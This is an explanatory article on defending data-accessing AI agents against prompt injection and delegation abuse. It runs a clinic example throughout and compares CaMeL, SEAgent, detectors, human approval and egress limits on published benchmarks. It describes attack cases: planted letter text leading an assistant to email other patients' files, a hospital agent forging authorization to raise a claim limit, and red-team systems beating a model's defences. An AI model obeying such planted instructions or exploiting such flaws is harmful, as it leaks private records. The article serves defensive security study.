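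Xu and colleagues compared two remedies. In one, each agent passed on a written policy that it could narrow but not widen, as the delegation rule requires. This eliminated the reserved actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls the tasks needed, because the agents couldn't foresee what later steps would require and narrowed the policy too much. Task completion fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points.

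A separate program kept a policy derived from the user's original request and checked every call against it. This reduced reserved actions for every model but didn't eliminate them. It blocked at most 3.5% of necessary calls and changed completion by no more than 4.5 points. Some of the remaining reserved actions occurred because the test automatically approved every call that the program referred to the user.

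These results are evidence against letting the agents in a chain choose how much to narrow their scope, but they don't undermine the formal rule. Software can reliably compute the overlap between two scopes once somebody has stated both. In the more successful remedy, however, a language model wrote the policy from the user's request. Its only inputs were that request and the list of tools, so text in a referral letter couldn't influence it, but it could misinterpret what the doctor wanted. A database filter based on her signed identity would still be necessary, because the policy records what she asked for and doesn't establish which files she may see.

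### Can the last agent verify what it receives?

The agent or database at the end of a chain of agents needs to know who sent the request and whether the original user authorised it. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested a way to verify both in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*. In their simulated insurance claim, a client's request passed through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Each sender signed its own request, and separate evidence of the original authorisation travelled along the chain.

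The checks rejected 14 of 15 kinds of tampering, including changed amounts, impersonated senders and reused requests. They added about 5 milliseconds. The tampering they missed added permission to approve the reimbursement to the permissions that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The software accepted this because it verified which agents were in the chain and their order, but not whether each agent's authority stayed within that of the agent before it. Donno and colleagues tested that component alone, so this wasn't a successful attack on the whole system.

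In another experiment, an attack passed every check. The agents protected the evidence of authorization with one shared secret key, and anyone who can verify evidence with such a key can also create it. A dishonest hospital agent used this to raise the claim limit from €120 to €9,000. The same weakness would let it change "this patient's file" to "all files". With the kind of signature the clinic's login service uses, the hospital could verify the patient's authorization but not create a new one.

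### What deployed systems lack

Little of this is standard in the tools companies use. *Delegation Without Trust* found that none of three popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) limits delegated authority by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does somewhat better, because its July 2026 authorization rules tie each token to a particular server, so a token for the calendar can't open the patient database. But the rules don't require authority to narrow when one agent delegates to another, and they provide no record of the agents a request has passed through.

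Many servers don't check a token at all. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, and 40.55% of them let anyone use their tools without logging in. Some of those may offer only public information, so the figure isn't a count of exposed customer databases, but the study did find sensitive data on servers of this kind. According to *Delegation Without Trust*, the study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the common standard for giving one program limited access to an account in another, and found at least one flaw in every one.

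A server can also check permission and then apply the result to the wrong caller. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) calls this caller identity confusion. The server authorises one caller, stores that status and reuses it for calls from somebody else. A reviewer who checks only that the server has an authorisation step may miss the fault. The paper's detector follows the code from each tool call to the data and tests whether the permission belongs to the caller making that call.

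Tokens contain too little information about the task. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary OAuth permission such as "read files" doesn't specify which files the task concerns, who may receive the contents or when the task is finished. If the doctor's token lasts an hour and the assistant finishes in two minutes, the assistant can keep reading for another 58 minutes. Newer extensions to OAuth can carry more detail, but there is no widely used vocabulary for describing a task's limits in a form that a database could enforce.

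They also describe a trade-off in where to put the check. Software close to the model has access to the user's request and the steps so far, but an agent may be able to reach the data by another route. The database can block every route but usually receives only a login and a query. They recommend checks at several levels, which makes the most sense if each check has a different job. For example, the database can keep the patient out of other people's files, while software closer to the conversation limits the doctor's session to one patient.

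These problems get worse when a chain crosses between organisations. If the clinic's assistant asks an insurer's agent about a claim, the insurer may be able to verify that the request came from the clinic, but not which doctor or patient it was for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists the lack of standards for agent identity among the gaps that no single organisation can close. Until such standards exist, the insurer's database can filter only by clinic, and a misled assistant could ask for every clinic patient's claims.

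## How much do filters, human approval and separating untrusted text add?

Database permissions can't stop instructions in the referral letter from making the doctor's AI assistant leak other patients' files, because the doctor is allowed to read them all. Limiting her session to one patient's records won't work if she wants a list of all her diabetic patients who are overdue for a check-up. For that request, the clinic has to control what the model reads, what it does next or where the results can go.

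### Detectors and warnings

An injection detector, usually a language model or a smaller classifier, scans incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an instruction to the agent. Other defences leave the text in place but mark it as untrusted, repeat the user's request after it, or train the model to ignore any instructions in it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that these defences generally rely on learned behaviour and give no firm guarantee.

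Suppose outsiders send the clinic 10,000 hostile messages and its detector misses 1% of them:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

The model then reads 100 hostile messages. If it obeys one in twenty, five attacks succeed. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls a 99% detection rate "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the 1% that gets through. That 1% miss rate would also come from tests on known attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that detectors haven't held up against attackers who adapt to them, so the miss rate could be much higher for someone who targets this clinic. A detector is more useful against people who send the same text to thousands of organisations.

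Filters also raise false alarms. If the clinic receives 100,000 messages a year and 100 are hostile, a detector that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop 99 attacks and 999 ordinary messages. Staff who have to release ten harmless messages for every hostile one may start releasing them all. Siu and colleagues attribute this trade-off to filters that judge text without its context. A filter that sees only the words "Please send us her latest blood results" can't tell whether they come from the practice treating the patient or from someone trying to steal her records.

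Some models now resist the standard attacks without added defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attempts in their tests, but they warn that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for attacking its own models, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

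### Read-only access and human approval

Read-only access keeps an agent from changing or deleting records, which Supabase says is most people's biggest worry. It also stops a leak if the agent can only get the stolen data out by writing it back into the database, as in the support-ticket test. It doesn't prevent a leak in the doctor's case, because the assistant can read the files and email them.

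Asking the doctor to approve each tool call could stop the leak. She would presumably refuse if she saw that the assistant was about to send 40 patients' files to an unfamiliar address. This works only if the approval request includes those details and she reads it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned off approval prompts and let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. Some reports involved both. These figures don't measure how often approval works, because users who refuse a harmful action in time have no harm to report.

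People who leave approval prompts on may stop reading them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described growing less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than trust.

Fewer approval requests would help. If the doctor gives the assistant 30 tasks a day and each takes 20 tool calls, approving every call would mean 600 decisions a day. If the software asked only about messages to new addresses, she might have just five. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems and found that most ask for approval of single commands or calls. Some instead let the user approve a whole plan, or ask only when an action would reach outside a restricted environment. Approving a plan protects records only if software then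 stops the agent from departing from it.

Approval also protects only the step it covers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval to send a reply doesn't stop the agent from reading sensitive records or from disclosing them by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what an agent can read and what it can send.

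### Limits on outgoing links and messages

Blocking an agent from sending anything to strangers keeps it from leaking records to them, even if the model follows every planted instruction. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests letting an email agent write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the message. It also suggests letting a web-searching agent visit only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it constructed itself. If Salesforce had applied that rule to images and link previews, the rule would have blocked the links that carried customer data out of Agentforce.

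Limits like these have to cover every route and work correctly on each. Salesforce's two failed controls show that this is hard. Such limits also restrict ordinary work. If the clinic's assistant may write only to practices in the clinic's directory, somebody has to add each new practice before the doctor can reply to it.

A list of trusted recipients doesn't prevent one patient's file from going to another patient's practice, because both practices are on the list. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) addresses this by storing with each sensitive record whom it concerns and who may receive it. Ordinary code then enforces those limits, whatever anyone has persuaded the model to do.

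### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and calls tools while another, with no tools, reads untrusted text. DeepMind's researchers pointed out that the reading model could still return a wrong value, such as an attacker's email address, which the planned action would then use, so CaMeL also tracks where each value came from.

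Suppose the doctor asks the assistant to summarise today's referral letter and email the summary to the practice named in it. With CaMeL, this would happen as follows:

1. The planning model receives her request and descriptions of the tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, gets a summary and an address from it, and sends the email.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the letter. The planning model never sees the contents.
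3. The reading model receives the letter and returns a summary and an address. It can't call any tools.
4. The software labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The summary and the address inherit the letter's labels.
5. Before the email goes out, the software compares the labels with the clinic's policy. Because the address came from an outsider's letter, the software asks the doctor to approve it unless the clinic already trusts it.

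Planted text asking for other patients' files fails to get them, because the program has no step that opens them. The text could still make the summary misleading.

DeepMind calls the labels capabilities, but they aren't the unforgeable references that Hardy preferred. *APPA* (2026), a later system, writes a label as a pair (R, t), which can be read as the set of people who may see a value and how far to trust it. When software combines values labelled (R, t) and (R′, t′), the result gets the label

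(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

Suppose the patient and clinic staff may see her file, while the referring practice and clinic staff may see the letter. Only clinic staff may then see a summary that draws on both, and the summary is only as trustworthy as the letter. The label would stop the assistant from sending her history to a stranger who wrote the letter. It would also stop the doctor from sending the summary to the referring practice, unless someone authorised an exception.

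Planning in advance rules out some jobs. If the doctor says "do whatever the letter asks", the planning model can't write the program, because the steps are in the letter. The program also depends on the format of each tool's output, which the model can't see in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the format to every tool description.

### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the material contains planted instructions. DeepMind's paper says that CaMeL effectively solves the benchmark. Later reruns agree about security but show large losses of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with RANDORI, an agent of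 their own. The table gives their results with GPT-5.2:

| Test | Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw, all tasks | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | CaMeL without policies | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | CaMeL with policies | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | RANDORI | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 |

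SecureClaw's own system completed 59 of the 97 tasks and also had a low rate of successful attacks. The two sets of tests used different tasks and software, so their completion rates aren't directly comparable.

Garby and colleagues used only 16 banking tasks, so each of their completion rates is uncertain by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points either way. But they saw almost the same drop with a second model, and they cite a similar one on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks. The system from *Language-Based Agent Control* completed 15 of those tasks without its policies and 8 with them, and CaMeL completed 7 with policies. Policies about where data may go seem to account for much of the lost usefulness.

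Planning before reading provides much of the security by itself. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed an action the user's task would never include. A plan written in advance normally stops those attacks without any labels. In the other 47, the plan already contained actions the attack could use. The doctor's request to email a summary has the same weakness, because the planted text only needs to change the address. Her clinic would therefore need the policies as well.

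RANDORI keeps its policies on but loses less usefulness. It tests its program in a simulation before touching real data, so it can correct mistakes without being influenced by outsiders' text. The planning model may also declare exceptions in advance, which let the program treat particular untrusted values as trusted. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker controlled the file. Without the exceptions, RANDORI blocked that attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks, dropping from 36 of 48 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus.

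Garby and colleagues also found flows of secret data that CaMeL's label tracking missed. They built RANDORI in a language with a machine-checked proof of noninterference, which means, roughly, that changing a secret can't change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, apart from whether the program finishes. This guarantee depends on developers labeling the data correctly, and each exception weakens it.

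### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

Two agents that each use CaMeL can be unsafe together, because text the first agent handles as data may reach the second as part of its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. The second agent's planning model sees only instructions from trusted sources, and its program receives the data.

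One study divided AgentDojo's tasks among several agents and tested five models, with 949 attacked runs for each model and arrangement. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with separate channels. GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable model, with corresponding rates of 36.1%, 0.5% and zero.

In another benchmark of professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. The separate channels lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. This kind of separation may therefore be practical with stronger models. But Peters-Gill and colleagues used no policies about where data may go, so their figures leave out what probably caused the larger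 loss in the banking tests.

Some agents use software through its screen, as the clinic's assistant might if the record system offered no other connection. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for such agents and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for pop-ups and failed clicks in advance. Its programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. Policies are also harder to apply, because a click might open a file or send one depending on what is on the screen.

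CaMeL takes longer to run as well. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

### Mandatory access control for agents

Mandatory access control imposes a central policy on every program, and the programs can't loosen it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents in a system called SEAgent. Unlike CaMeL, SEAgent lets one model both read untrusted text and choose actions, but it tracks how information moves.

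In SEAgent, each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trustworthy and whether it is personal. Databases and other agents have labels too. While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to which. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the path leading to it against the policy and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

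One rule that Ji and colleagues tested blocks email once the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. This would stop the leak at the clinic, but it would also prevent the doctor from emailing a patient's results to anyone. The clinic could make the rule more precise, for example by allowing email to certain domains. SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, so a forgotten rule leaves records exposed, whereas ScopeGate denies any tool its policy doesn't list.

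On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against one protected by SEAgent. On the InjecAgent benchmark, attempts to steal data succeeded 43% to 46% of the time without protection and never with SEAgent.

Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a third benchmark, API-Bank. SEAgent raised no false alarms on tasks with one or two tools and two on longer tasks (5.1%). Compared with the unprotected agent, its share of correct tool calls was slightly higher on tasks with one tool and with three or more, but fell from 79% to 71% on tasks with two. In a separate test with the component that carries information between requests, average correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, and single-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8. The policy checks took only a few thousandths of a second.

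SEAgent's security and false-alarm figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that it can be both safe and useful on the same tasks. Both false alarms occurred after the agent read Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled untrustworthy. They suggest labelling it trusted in a real deployment. That would remove the false alarms, but it would also remove the protection against text that strangers plant on Wikipedia.

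### Restricting the query as the model writes it

A method published by Miyamoto and colleagues in July 2026 prevents text-to-SQL models from writing queries that use columns in prohibited ways. With the best of the three open models tested, it produced a permitted, working query for 88.7% of Spider questions, compared with 50.1% when the rules were only in the prompt. On BIRD, the figures were 78.0% and 31.9%.

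Much of the improvement came from questions whose obvious query would break the rules. On Spider, the same model found a permitted alternative for 88% of those questions, up from 3%. Some users would therefore get something other than what they asked for, perhaps an average salary instead of individual salaries.

Because the model writes each query only once, the method used at most 10% more tokens than an ordinary prompt. Having the model verify its own query could nearly double token use. The method also allowed no violations in a test of 19,624 questions with simpler rules that made each column either visible or hidden.

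If an analyst's agent is allowed to use salaries only in averages, planted text can't make it write a query that lists individual salaries. But this method doesn't restrict which rows the agent can query or where the results go. The doctor is allowed to read every column of every file, so the method wouldn't protect her patients from the letter.

### Who writes the policy?

All of these designs depend on someone stating in advance what an agent may do:

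| Design | Who is supposed to write the rules | Where the rules came from in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Users, or whoever runs the agent | Peters-Gill and colleagues used none; Garby and colleagues ran it with and without its policies |
| RANDORI | Developers, with exceptions from the planning model | The researchers and the planning model |
| SEAgent | Developers or service providers, with changes by users | Four rules from the researchers; labels from a language model, which people corrected |
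| Column rules | The company that provides the data | A formula based on column names and past use |

The results therefore don't show how well a clinic's own staff would write the rules. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system. He is nervous about any design that makes users think about policies.

Detailed rules can express more of what an organisation wants, but they are harder to get right. *SPA* (2026) points out that when a system has separate rules for each tool, its security depends on those rules being correct and complete. *APPA* eases the work by letting developers add labels gradually, so an agent can use a tool before anyone has labelled it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* can infer who may receive a record from contact lists and existing permissions, though it would presumably copy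 any mistakes in them.

When SEAgent prompts a user about an action, the user can choose to always allow that pattern, which adds a rule to the policy. A tired doctor could create a permanent exception this way, so the quality of the policy again depends on whether she reads the prompt.

### Off production data, in layers, or by design?

Supabase's advice to keep agents off production data would rule out the clinic's assistant, because the doctor needs real files. Meta accepts that some agents must work with private data. Under its Rule of Two, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The properties are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The doctor's assistant has all three when it reads the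 letter, opens patient files and can send email. Under the rule, the assistant could keep the first two if it wrote only to trusted recipients or if the doctor checked each message.

The rule covers more than Willison's lethal trifecta because it also counts changes that send no data out, such as encrypting a customer table. An agent may switch properties during a session if the switch can't complete an attack. For instance, it could search the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before opening private files. Meta lists excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't solve, so the clinic would still need database limits to keep one patient out of another's file.

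Meta's own support assistant seems to have had all three properties when it launched five months after the rule appeared. It lacked a check on email addresses, which could have served as the reliable check the rule requires.

Other current guidance combines several imperfect safeguards. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list of the top ten risks for agents in December 2025, including hijacked behaviour, misuse of tools and abuse of identity and privileges. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes OWASP's principle of "least agency", giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task needs. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials for each task and asks companies to consider the worst thing an agent could complete before someone else has to make a decision. Its guide cites an AI Agent Standards Initiative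 at the US standards agency, NIST. David C gives similar advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. In the earlier example, a detector and a resistant model reduced 10,000 hostile messages to five that worked. A limit on outgoing data that stopped 99% of those would leave an average of 0.05 successful messages. This calculation assumes the layers fail independently, but one carefully written message might get past both the detector and the model. If the outgoing limit has a flaw like the expired domain at Salesforce, all five could get through.

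This is why *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as untrusted and enforcing limits in the software around it. The paper still supports several defences. Supabase suggests CaMeL to companies that run the whole system, including the model. The disagreement is mostly over whether a company should connect an agent to real records when the remaining protection depends on a model or a tired employee making the right choice.

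Guarantees by design are stronger evidence of safety than a low attack success rate on a benchmark, because they don't depend on which attacks the testers tried. But they show only that the software follows its policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes verifying whether a policy matches what people intended as an open research problem. Even with a perfect version of CaMeL, the clinic would still have to decide whether a summary of a patient's file may go to the practice that referred her.
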